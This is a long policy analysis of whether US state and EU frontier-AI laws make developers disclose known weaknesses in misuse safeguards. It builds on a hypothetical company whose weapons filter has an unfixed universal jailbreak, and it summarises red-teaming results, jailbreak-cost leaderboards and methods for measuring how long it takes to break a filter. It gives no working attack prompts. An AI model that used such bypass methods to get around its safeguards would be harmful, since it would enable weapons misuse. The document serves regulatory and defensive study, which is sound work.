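If fixing the filter delayed the launch by a week, and the new model brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, the delay would put off about $38 million in sales. A $1 million penalty would be small by comparison, even if the state were certain to discover the omission. Under the EU rule, a 10% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of $60 million. These figures exaggerate the difference between the two laws, because the Commission may fine much less than the maximum and some of the delayed sales would arrive later. Customers might also leave if they learned that the company had hidden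 a broken weapons filter.

Older laws could allow larger penalties in the United States. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each communication as a separate violation. If Alder sent a misleading claim about its filter to 10,000 customers, the maximum penalty would be $25 million. The state would first have to prove that the claim was misleading, and a judge could then set a much lower amount.

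The Commission also has more ways to find an omission. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The state acts give no official the right to test a model. California's floor analysis estimated that enforcement staff at the state Department of Justice might cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which would pay for only a few lawyers. New York's new office should have more secure funding, because large developers have to cover its costs.

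Members of the public can't enforce the state acts themselves. The New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's act has no such clause, but only the state's Attorney General can recover its penalties. Employees can sue over retaliation against them.

### Complaints and official action so far

The SB 53 complaint that OpenAI disputed in February 2026 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The watchdog could make its allegation from outside the company because it could compare OpenAI's conduct with OpenAI's public framework. If Alder leaves its jailbreak out of every public document, outsiders cannot make a similar comparison.

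California's Attorney General cited older laws instead of SB 53 in the caption of the November suit against OpenAI. This may be because those laws let a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for monetary penalties. New York and Illinois cannot have penalised anyone under their acts yet, since both take effect on 1 January 2027.

Euractiv reported in August 2026, the month the European Commission's enforcement powers began, that the EU had asked AI developers to detail their security practices. Developers may answer questions about security by describing how they protect their model weights, without mentioning jailbreaks. To learn about Alder's filter this way, the Commission would also have to ask about misuse safeguards.

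Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report on whistleblower complaints. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers might learn how many employees complained but not which companies they worked for.

### Whether federal law could remove the state duties

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (pre-empts) it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

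A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. The state duties stay in force unless Congress or a valid federal agency rule overrides them, or a court strikes them down. Congress had not overridden them by the end of November 2026. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar new transparency obligations. Depending on how courts read "new", that could leave SB 53 in force but stop California from adding a duty to report known limits.

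California and New York let officials accept an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's, but only for reports of critical safety incidents. A developer that used this option would still have to publish its transparency reports under state law. The Illinois version also covers risk mitigation and audits. According to Morrison Foerster, a federal scheme would need its own independent audits to qualify there.

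If Congress removed the state reporting duties without replacing them, Alder's tester could no longer report a breach of them. Alder would still have to describe the jailbreak to the AI Office if it had signed the EU code, and general consumer law would probably still forbid it from misleading its customers. But no American rule written for frontier models would require Alder to publish anything about its model's risks.

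## How other fields require residual risk to be disclosed

Alder's committee accepted the risk from a jailbreak that works one time in five, and the state acts may require nothing further. In some other fields, a company that accepts a risk must still disclose it, or its product carries a rating that shows how well it resists attack.

| Field | What the company or label states | Who receives it | Form | Who checks it |
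|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the EU | Risks that remain, even if acceptable | Users; also the public for implants and the riskiest devices | Instructions for use; public summary | An independent assessor, except for most low-risk devices |
| IT products under the Common Criteria | How strong an attacker the product resists | Buyers; the certifier gets the details | Public certification report; confidential test report | A licensed laboratory and a certification body |
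| Burglary-resistant safes | Minutes of attack, and the tools used | Buyers and insurers | Label on the safe | A testing laboratory |
| Company securities in the US | Material risks to an investment | Investors | A section of the annual report or prospectus | Securities regulator and courts |

### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard. As BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains, a manufacturer first controls each risk separately. It then weighs all the remaining risks together against the device's benefits, because several small risks can add up to a large one. If the total is too high, the manufacturer must add protections, change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

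After deciding that the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must still tell users about the significant risks that remain, according to the standard's foreword as quoted by the professional association RAPS. For example, breaking up kidney stones with shock waves may later cause blood in the patient's urine. The treatment may be well worth it, but the patient and doctor need to know about this risk to choose between treatments.

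EU law follows the same order. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to reduce risks until they are "judged acceptable" and then to "inform users of any residual risks". Under a rule like this, Alder's committee could approve the release, but Alder would still have to disclose the jailbreak.

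The word "any" may overstate the duty. In *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers to manufacturers' questions, BSI pointed out that another clause refers to risks "which are required to be communicated", which suggests that some are not. The ISO standard also lets manufacturers decide which risks to disclose. BSI, which assesses devices for the EU market, said it would accept either full or selective disclosure until it had further guidance, but a manufacturer that discloses selectively must record why it included or left out each risk. SB 53 does not require a developer to record why it left a jailbreak out of its report.

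For most implants and for devices in the highest risk class, manufacturers must also publish a summary of safety and performance. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022), non-binding guidance from a body representing all EU countries, says that the summary should include:

- how often each harm occurs, and over what period, such as five or ten years after implantation;
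- where the figures come from, including any reliance on voluntary reports, which miss many cases;
- unfavourable and inconclusive results as well as favourable ones.

An independent assessor, called a notified body, compares the summary with the manufacturer's technical files, usually before it issues a certificate. The manufacturer must then keep the summary up to date.

Pairing a rate with a period would improve many AI reports. "One attempt in five succeeds" and "a user has a 49% chance of success within three attempts" describe the same jailbreak, but the second helps a reader judge whether monitoring will stop that user in time.

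The EU may relax these rules. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the Commission wants fewer devices to need a public summary and would end the separate validation by notified bodies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) is still going through Parliament. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee adopted a position on 3 December 2026, insisting that the reform must not lower patient safety standards.

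The comparison with AI is weakest on deliberate misuse. Medical device makers must consider foreseeable misuse, but this mostly means mistakes such as storing a product at the wrong temperature. Publishing a weakness in an AI model's filter might also attract people who exploit it, whereas publishing the rate of an implant's side effect doesn't make the side effect more common.

Devices also change more slowly. Under the EU proposal, manufacturers could agree on some changes with a notified body in advance and make them without fresh approval, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. A similar plan could cover routine adjustments to Alder's filter, but Alder can't plan its response to a new jailbreak in advance.

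### Ratings based on the effort of an attack

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products that face deliberate attackers, such as smart cards and firewalls. A vendor pays a licensed laboratory to attack its product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work.

The laboratory scores each successful attack on five factors, and a harder attack gets more points. Suppose Alder's contractor, a single expert with an ordinary laptop and only public information, took five days to find the jailbreak. On the general scale in the standard's testing manual, the attack would score as follows:

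| Factor | Alder's contractor | Points | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week | 1 | 19 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | 9 |
| Total | | 7 | |

A product gets even the lowest resistance rating only if every successful attack scores at least 10, so Alder's filter would fail. The highest rating requires 25 points, so the filter would have to resist the same expert for more than six months.

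Anthropic's standard for the Fable 5 filters is that they should hold up for several days against top experts. Filters that meet it might not earn a rating either, because a successful attack within a week by a team with several kinds of expertise scores 9. These scores are low partly because anyone can reach a public chatbot with ordinary equipment. A smart card earns extra points because attackers must obtain the card and sometimes use a laboratory.

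The method partly answers the objection that a published time depends on who the testers were. On this scale, attackers who need confidential design information score up to 11 points more than those who use public information. A reader who knows all five factors can therefore interpret the time much better.

The Common Criteria also give the certifier more information than buyers. The laboratory must report "residual vulnerabilities" and their scores to the certifier in confidence. These are weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the rating assumes could exploit. The public certification report gives the product's rating and the conditions under which it applies, but usually omits attack details.

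UL, an American testing company, gives a burglary-resistant safe a TL-15 rating if its testers, using common hand and power tools, can't get in through the door or front within 15 minutes. For a TL-30 rating, the testers get 30 minutes and some additional cutting tools. Only time spent working on the safe counts, and neither rating covers cutting torches. A buyer can therefore tell from the label how long the safe resisted attack and which tools the test excluded.

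A safe's rating in minutes is most useful to a buyer who knows how quickly help will arrive. A TL-15 safe may be adequate if guards respond to an alarm in ten minutes, but not if they take an hour. Alder's monitoring serves as the alarm. Alder would have to publish both how much effort the jailbreak takes and how long it takes to close an account before anyone could judge how well the two measures work together.

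These ratings work less well when attackers share methods. A burglar who knows where to drill still has to drill through the steel, but someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum may need only a few seconds, even if it took months to find. The Common Criteria guidance for smart cards partly deals with this by scoring the effort to discover an attack separately from the effort to repeat it. For a jailbreak, the score for repeating it could be close to zero as soon as the method leaks.

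A Common Criteria certificate also applies to one version of a product in one configuration. A vendor that makes a major change needs a new evaluation, which can take months. If Alder changed its filter every week, its certificate would rarely describe the filter that customers were using.

### Risk factors and the securities safe harbour

US companies that sell shares to the public must describe the material factors that make an investment risky. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required these "risk factors" in annual reports since 2005, and required them in prospectuses before that. Its rules discourage companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. Since 2020, companies that list such general risks have had to put them at the end of the section. If the section is longer than 15 pages, companies must also summarise it in no more than two pages.

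The SEC's staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. They can ask for changes, but they don't normally audit the company's internal evidence about each risk. Investors may find an omission later and sue. A company that warns an event could happen when it already has may be telling a half-truth.

In 1995, Congress gave companies an incentive to disclose risks. Investors generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement, such as a sales forecast, if the company identified it as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make it wrong. This safe harbour applies to private lawsuits but not to SEC enforcement, and it excludes initial public offerings.

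*Asher v. Baxter International* (2004) shows what a "meaningful" warning can require. Baxter, a maker of medical products, forecast growth and listed several general risks. Its share price fell after disappointing results, and investors sued. A federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case at an early stage because Baxter might have left out the main risks it knew about. The court also noted that the warnings had stayed the same while the risks changed.

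Alder could similarly publish a standard warning that "no safeguard is perfect" with every new model. The warning would be true whether a jailbreak worked one time in a thousand or nine times in ten, so readers would learn nothing from it about the current filter.

One weakness of the safe harbour is that several federal courts have read it to protect companies that give adequate warnings, even if they knew their forecasts were false. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that predicted its filter would keep working but did not believe it. It would not obviously protect the claim that a filter "stops 95% of harmful requests", because that claim is about present performance.

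Securities rules also depend on investors who can sell their shares, measure their losses and sue. Potential victims of a biological weapon have nothing comparable to sell, and a jailbreak that nobody has used for harm causes no measurable loss.

### What readers learn from risk factors

Research suggests that risk factors contain some information, although critics often call them boilerplate. Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, counted words about different kinds of risk in annual reports. Companies that faced more of a particular risk wrote more about it, and investors' assessments of risk changed after publication. This makes it unlikely that the companies all copied the same text.

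Specific risk disclosures appear to be more useful than general ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, used a program to measure the proportion of words in each risk-factor section that were names, places, dates or amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific sections, and analysts could assess those companies' risks better. The study shows an association, and companies that write specific warnings may differ in other ways.

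The effect may also fade. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that after the 2008 financial crisis, the market reacted less than before to warnings about companies' access to finance.

A mandate may still help companies that disclose poorly. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) compared disclosures before and after the SEC began requiring risk warnings in annual reports in 2005. When the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more, updated their warnings more and wrote them more readably. The gap narrowed after 2005 because lower-risk companies improved. A law may have a similar effect on AI developers that would otherwise publish little.

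Even investors can overlook useful information. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' reports with their earlier ones. It calculated that buying shares in companies whose reports changed little, and betting against those whose reports changed a lot, could have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict. Changes to risk factors were especially informative. Prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors had not noticed the changes.

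Few people may have opened the reports. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) found from the SEC's server records that investors requested the average annual report only about 28 times immediately after it was filed.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Consumers read even less. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did left too quickly to have read more than a small part.

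The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such results are typical. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must provide it, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for people's attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because they look like action and cost the government little.

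Richard Craswell replies in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) that judging disclosure only by whether it improves people's choices is too narrow a test, because a rule can also succeed by giving companies a reason to improve their products. Alder might fix its filter to avoid having to report the jailbreak, even if no customer would have read the report. Ryan Bubb, in a 2015 review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, also argues that evidence of many failures doesn't justify giving up on disclosure as a whole.

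Evidence for this indirect effect is mixed. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that a regional salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison. After accounting for the outbreak, they found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

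Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strongest against disclosures meant for consumers. Safeguard reports can be useful with far fewer readers, because one researcher or regulator who notices a serious weakness can alert many others. But the reports need enough detail for those readers to spot weaknesses, and someone must be able to act on what they find.

### Three gaps in AI transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws about AI training data. Each ignores a gap between publishing information and achieving a law's purpose.

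The first is the specification gap, in which the information a law requires can't serve the law's goal. A California law on training data requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information. This doesn't tell a particular person whether a developer used their data. To find out, they would need a way to query the dataset. SB 53 has a similar gap. The Legislature wanted the public to have accurate information, but Alder can arguably comply without mentioning the jailbreak.

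A law can require disclosures that no one checks. Shen and colleagues note that enforcement of nutrition labels, which are often proposed as a model for AI labels, has been weak. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

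Misuse safeguards are in one respect easier to check than training data, because an outsider can attack a filter but usually can't reconstruct a dataset from a model's answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended combining published information with independent verification of safety claims, an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53 later adopted more of the publication part than the verification part.

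The third, the impact gap, remains even when disclosures are accurate. Readers may not understand them, or may have no better product to switch to. If every leading model has a known universal jailbreak, a customer who learns about Alder's has little reason to leave. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After US law required food labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. A developer could likewise bury the jailbreak among a hundred trivial limitations.

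Shen and colleagues recommend standardizing formats and supporting intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain technical disclosures. Intermediaries could also compare Alder's reports over time, as Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen did with annual reports, and notice when a warning disappeared. They would need to know which version of the filter each report described, because a jailbreak missing from the latest report might mean that Alder had fixed it or had only stopped mentioning it.

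## How a rule could require known limits to be stated

A workable rule has to specify which known limits developers must disclose, what they must report about each one, by when and to whom. A law that only told developers to "disclose known limits" would be easy to satisfy with a standard warning or a long list of trivial weaknesses.

### A model clause

A legislature could add a clause like this to either state act:

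> (1) This section applies when a large frontier developer releases a frontier model that, without safeguards, could give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a large-scale cyberattack. (2) Before release, the developer must report every known limit of its safeguards that has let a tester get at least half the help the model gives without them. (3) The developer must list the ordinary conditions of use under which nobody has tested the safeguards. (4) A developer that claims its safeguards are adequate, or the remaining risk acceptable, must identify the tests that support the claim and any results that count against it. (5) When the developer confirms a new limit of the kind described in (2), it must tell the regulator within five business days and update the public summary within 30 days. (6) The developer must send the full report to the regulator and publish a summary, which may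 omit how an attack works but must state that it succeeded.

Paragraph (1) limits the duty to models whose release depends on safeguards. It covers help with a large cyberattack even if people direct every step, a case the current definition of catastrophic risk apparently leaves out.

Paragraph (2) sets the severity threshold at one half, a figure from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against universal jailbreaks. Its graders counted an answer as a success for the attacker if it scored at least 50% of what the same model scored without safeguards. The threshold concerns how useful an answer is, not how often the attack works, so Alder couldn't omit its jailbreak on the grounds that it fails four times in five. One half is still arbitrary. An answer that scores 45% on the hardest step of making a weapon may help more than one that scores 60% on an easy step, so the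 regulator should be able to lower the threshold for particular steps. A definition of "known" should also include whatever the developer's testers and contractors have found. Otherwise managers could avoid the duty by not asking them.

The words "ordinary conditions of use" in paragraph (3) limit the list. Alder's model supports forty languages and its testers used only English, so Alder would have to list the other thirty-nine, but not languages the model doesn't support.

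Paragraph (4) applies only to developers that make an adequacy claim. Alder could avoid it by making no such claim, but its report would then describe a working jailbreak without any reassurance, and customers would probably ask why it offered none.

The 30 days in paragraph (5) give the developer some time to weaken an attack before the public hears about it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) similarly assumes that a developer can bring a rising risk back under control within a month, but calls the month an arbitrary stand-in. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Paragraph (5) would require Alder to report the jailbreak that an outside researcher showed it a month after release.

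### What the report would need to contain

Calls for this kind of reporting predate all three instruments. The advocacy group CDT (2024) urged the US AI Safety Institute to encourage developers to document how robust their guardrails are and to explain how uncertain those findings become when another company builds a product on the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* provides the closest thing to an outline. It recommends that a developer:

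1. state what its safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind;
2. describe the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gather evidence of how well they work, partly through third parties;
4. plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear;
5. decide whether all this is sufficient, and write down why.

The institute also offers a template of questions and sees value in publishing a redacted version of the final justification. The institute's first step is easy to overlook, but a result means little without it, because a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a trained biologist.

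*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, is more exact about individual tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, but many of its items would also suit tests of safeguards. A report should identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active during the test and the number of runs. It should also state what result would prove its conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer shows it to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about it.

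STREAM covers benchmarks, in which every model gets the same questions, so a rule for reports on safeguards can't simply copy it. Because red-teamers change their approach as they learn, these reports also need to state how much time, skill and access the red-teamers had.

Clymer and colleagues show how to record that time. Each red-teamer gets a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the hours spent. The curve shows both when the first break occurs and how quickly further answers follow. Suppose two filters each yield a first harmful answer after 40 hours. With the first filter, the attacker gets the next 29 answers in another hour, so thirty answers take 41 hours. With the second, each further answer takes ten more hours, so thirty answers take 330.

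The developer would test account bans separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first team's hours for each ban. If a tester would have lost eight accounts and each takes five hours to replace, the developer adds 40 hours.

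More recently, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four leading models in July 2026 and estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak for each. Their report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models they could only estimate a minimum, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts at $14,000.

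Developers could probably use one form for several regulators. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, presents a single report on the internal use of models that is meant to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. The report covers safeguards and residual risks, with most of the indicators about malicious insiders reserved for regulators.

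### The form filled in for Alder's model

Suppose Alder has now tested its account monitoring as well as its filter. All the figures here are invented.

| Field | Full report to the regulator | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Harm assumed | Expert-level help in making a biological weapon | The same |
| Attacker assumed | One person with little training in biology and less than $30,000 | The same |
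| Red-teaming hours and access | An employee who knew the filter's design, 80 hours; a contractor with a customer's access, 120 hours | The same |
| Breaks found, and whether fixed | Split requests: fixed, 0 of 300 retests succeeded. Universal jailbreak: not fixed, 60 of 300 retests succeeded. Methods available for inspection | Two breaks; one fixed, the other still works about one time in five |
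| Time and cost to first break | Employee: 6 hours. Contractor: 40 hours and $8,000 in fees | Hours for an insider, days for an outsider |
| Share of the domain opened | 34 of 40 test questions, listed by topic | Most of the domain |
| Detection rate and delay | Monitoring closed 41 of 50 test accounts after the third attempt and the other 9 after the tenth | Monitoring closes most accounts after a few attempts |
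| Conditions not tested | 39 of the 40 supported languages | Most supported languages |
| Basis for the adequacy claim | The monitoring test, and the committee's view that a weapon takes many correct answers; the unfixed jailbreak counts against it | The same |
| Conditions that void the result | The jailbreak works more than two times in five; most accounts survive more than three attempts; Alder substantially changes the model or filter | The same, without the exact figures |

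The description of the attacker follows Clymer and colleagues, who define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

A regulator could use these entries to check the committee's reasoning. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 49% for an account closed after three attempts and 89% for an account closed after ten. The average across the 50 test accounts is about 56%. Using a second account raises the chance to about 81%, so the jailbreak looks like a serious problem.

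But Alder could use the same figures in its defence. An account yields 0.85 dangerous answers on average before monitoring closes it, so someone who needed thirty answers would go through about 35 accounts. That might take a lot of time and attract attention, depending on how easily a banned user can open a new account. Alder's form doesn't include this information. The regulator should ask for it, ideally as measured by a separate test of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe.

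### What zero breaks in 300 attempts shows

Alder's form records that the split-request attack failed in all 300 retests after the company changed its filter, but those results don't prove that the attack never works.

Let *p* be the chance that one retest succeeds. If the retests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

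*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 attempts, the bound is 3/300, or about 1%. If the attack worked more than 1% of the time, a test of this size would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success.

Alder can therefore report that the split-request attack probably works less than 1% of the time. But if the true rate were 1%, someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

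The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Timm and colleagues show how much this limit matters. They built attacks from 67 techniques, first combining them at random and then letting experts choose the combinations. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
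|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A tester who made only 50 random tries against Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had a 40% chance of finding nothing, and in that case could have reported an upper bound of 6% on the success rate. That bound would have been correct for random tries, but the experts succeeded 46% of the time using the same techniques.

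Even these experts did not adapt to the model's answers, because Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks. An attacker who adapts can learn from each refusal which words set off the filter. Their attempts are therefore not independent, and the formula doesn't apply.

An attacker also needs only one method that works. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Suppose that one combination in 10,000 reliably gets past a filter. A test of 300 random combinations would find none that work 97% of the time, and the developer could then truthfully report an upper bound of 1% on the share that work. Yet 10,000 working combinations would exist, and an attacker who found one could use it on every request until the developer fixed the filter.

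GPT-5.6 Sol may be a real example. It withstood all 1,500 combinations, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got the model to help with cyberattacks. *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk on the UK institute's work, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, but that testers still broke every system.

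For attackers who adapt, hours of effort are a better measure than the number of attempts. If breaks occur at a steady rate and testers find none in 300 hours, the average time to a break is probably more than 300/3, or 100 hours. This estimate applies only to people with skill and access similar to the testers', so any report that gives the hours should also describe the testers.

### Who could adopt the clause

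New York could probably act fastest, because it may not need a new statute. The EU has the least to add. California and Congress would both have to pass legislation.

#### New York

Section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act authorises the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules to implement the act. Under the New York State Senate bill, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would facilitate safety and transparency. The section's examples cover information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the submission of frameworks to the office.

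Permission to "consider" a requirement probably includes permission to impose it. A developer could argue otherwise, but the same section gives the office the power to make rules, and there would be little point in letting it consider requirements it could never adopt. The examples are also not exhaustive, since the list begins with "including but not limited to".

Developers have a better argument based on the act's history. New York courts sometimes strike down agency rules that settle policy questions that belong to the legislature. Lawmakers removed the June 2025 clause on the critical failure of controls, and a developer would accuse the office of putting it back. The office could reply that the old clause required emergency reports within 72 hours, while the new rule would add detail to a risk summary that the act already requires. It could also cite the legislature's findings, which,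 much like California's, call for standardised disclosures.

A rule under section 1429 would have other limits:

- It has to serve the act's purpose, which centres on catastrophic risk, so it might not reach cyberattacks that people direct.
- The act's exemptions from the freedom of information law wouldn't cover a new report on safeguards, so the office would have to rely on that law's general exemptions or inspect attack methods without keeping copies.
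- The office probably couldn't promise developers protection from lawsuits, because the Attorney General enforces the act.

Penalties should be less of a problem. The Attorney General can already seek them when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a document required "under this article", which would presumably include documents required by a rule.

The office doesn't appear to have used this power yet. A guide to the act in National Law Review, current to late November 2026, describes guidance on quarterly filings but no additional reporting rule. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul said in September she would explore ways to build on the act. From 2028, the office must include any recommended changes to the act in its annual report.

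State lawmakers have proposed a stronger statute, RAISE Act 2.0. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill would also require annual outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and a senior officer's certification of filings. The article doesn't mention a duty to report the known limits of safeguards.

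Such a duty would make the bill's other parts more useful. An officer can honestly certify Alder's current report because no field covers the jailbreak. With the model clause in force, the officer would have to include the jailbreak or certify a false document. If Alder left it out for 30 days, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $30 million, compared with $1 million today.

#### The European Union

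Signatories to the EU code must already describe the limitations of their safeguards to the AI Office. The Office could use guidance or a template to ask them to add which conditions were not tested, how many hours and what access testers had, and how long testers took to first break the safeguards. It could start from GovAI's recommendations on biological safeguards.

The public summary is harder to change. Requiring it to state known limits would probably mean revising the code, and the new requirement would not bind a developer that declined to sign unless the Commission gave the code general validity.

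#### California

California could add known limits to the list of summaries in section 22757.12(c)(2). Legislators could borrow wording from the July 2025 text of SB 53. They would also need to repeal or narrow clause (c)(4), which makes fuller disclosure optional, and give a state office the right to see what developers redact.

An amendment would have firmer legal authority than a New York rule, and it could include protections for candid developers. But the trade groups that welcomed the move to short summaries in 2025 would presumably oppose it. SB 53 gives no office a general power like the one in section 1429, so California can't add the duty without the Legislature.

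#### Federal law

A federal statute could set one form for the whole country and override conflicting state rules, but federal politics currently favour lighter duties. President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* notes.

The pending FRONTIER Act would bar new transparency obligations. If Congress enacted such a bar, a New York rule adopted afterward would probably count as new, even though section 1429 predates the bar. A state that wants to require developers to state known limits therefore has a reason to adopt the rule soon.

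The federal government may also challenge state duties in court. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* reports that the order's litigation task force is to contest state AI laws on First Amendment and other grounds. Courts are usually more willing to let a government require facts than opinions. The model clause mostly requires facts, such as how many attacks succeeded, and only developers that have claimed adequacy must defend that claim.

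### Whether developers would answer with boilerplate

Developers' frameworks give some reason to expect vague answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps or would take them "as appropriate", so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had kept their commitments.

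Those low scores partly reflect how new the field is, and the companies wrote the documents without a fixed format. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

Requiring numbers makes it harder to fill a report with boilerplate. Alder can't enter "no safeguard is perfect" in a field for the time to the first break. It could still write "several hours", or use a generous definition of a fix, so the rule should require the underlying counts. Developers should also list serious limits in order of severity and record what has changed since the last report. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, and outsiders struggle to notice such changes without a change log.

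Some fields will still allow vague answers, because no number can fully capture why a committee accepted a risk. But a vague reason looks much worse beside a 20% success rate than it does on its own.

### Whether the rule would punish the candid developer

If Birch reports a jailbreak and its competitors report none, customers may conclude that Birch has the weakest filter, when it may only have the most honest staff. This risk is a strong objection to voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one to a duty that applies to every large developer, because Birch's competitors would have to answer the same questions. Their reports would show if they had found no jailbreaks because they had done little testing.

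A safe harbour could remove some of the remaining legal risk:

> A developer does not mislead the public about a known limit if it reported that limit specifically, on time, and as accurately as it could at that point. This rule does not protect general warnings, statements the developer knew were false, or the decision to release the model.

The safe harbour would give Alder more certainty than the good-faith exception does if a later test showed that its jailbreak worked more often than it had reported. Alder's lawyers would therefore have less reason to delete the figure. The text also excludes statements that the developer knew were false, which would avoid a weakness of the safe harbour in securities law.

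A developer should get protection for describing a danger honestly, but that protection shouldn't cover creating the danger. Developers might ask for a broader rule that nobody can use an admission against them in court. That would go too far, because if someone used the jailbreak to hurt people, the victims would need to show that Alder knew about it and released the model anyway.

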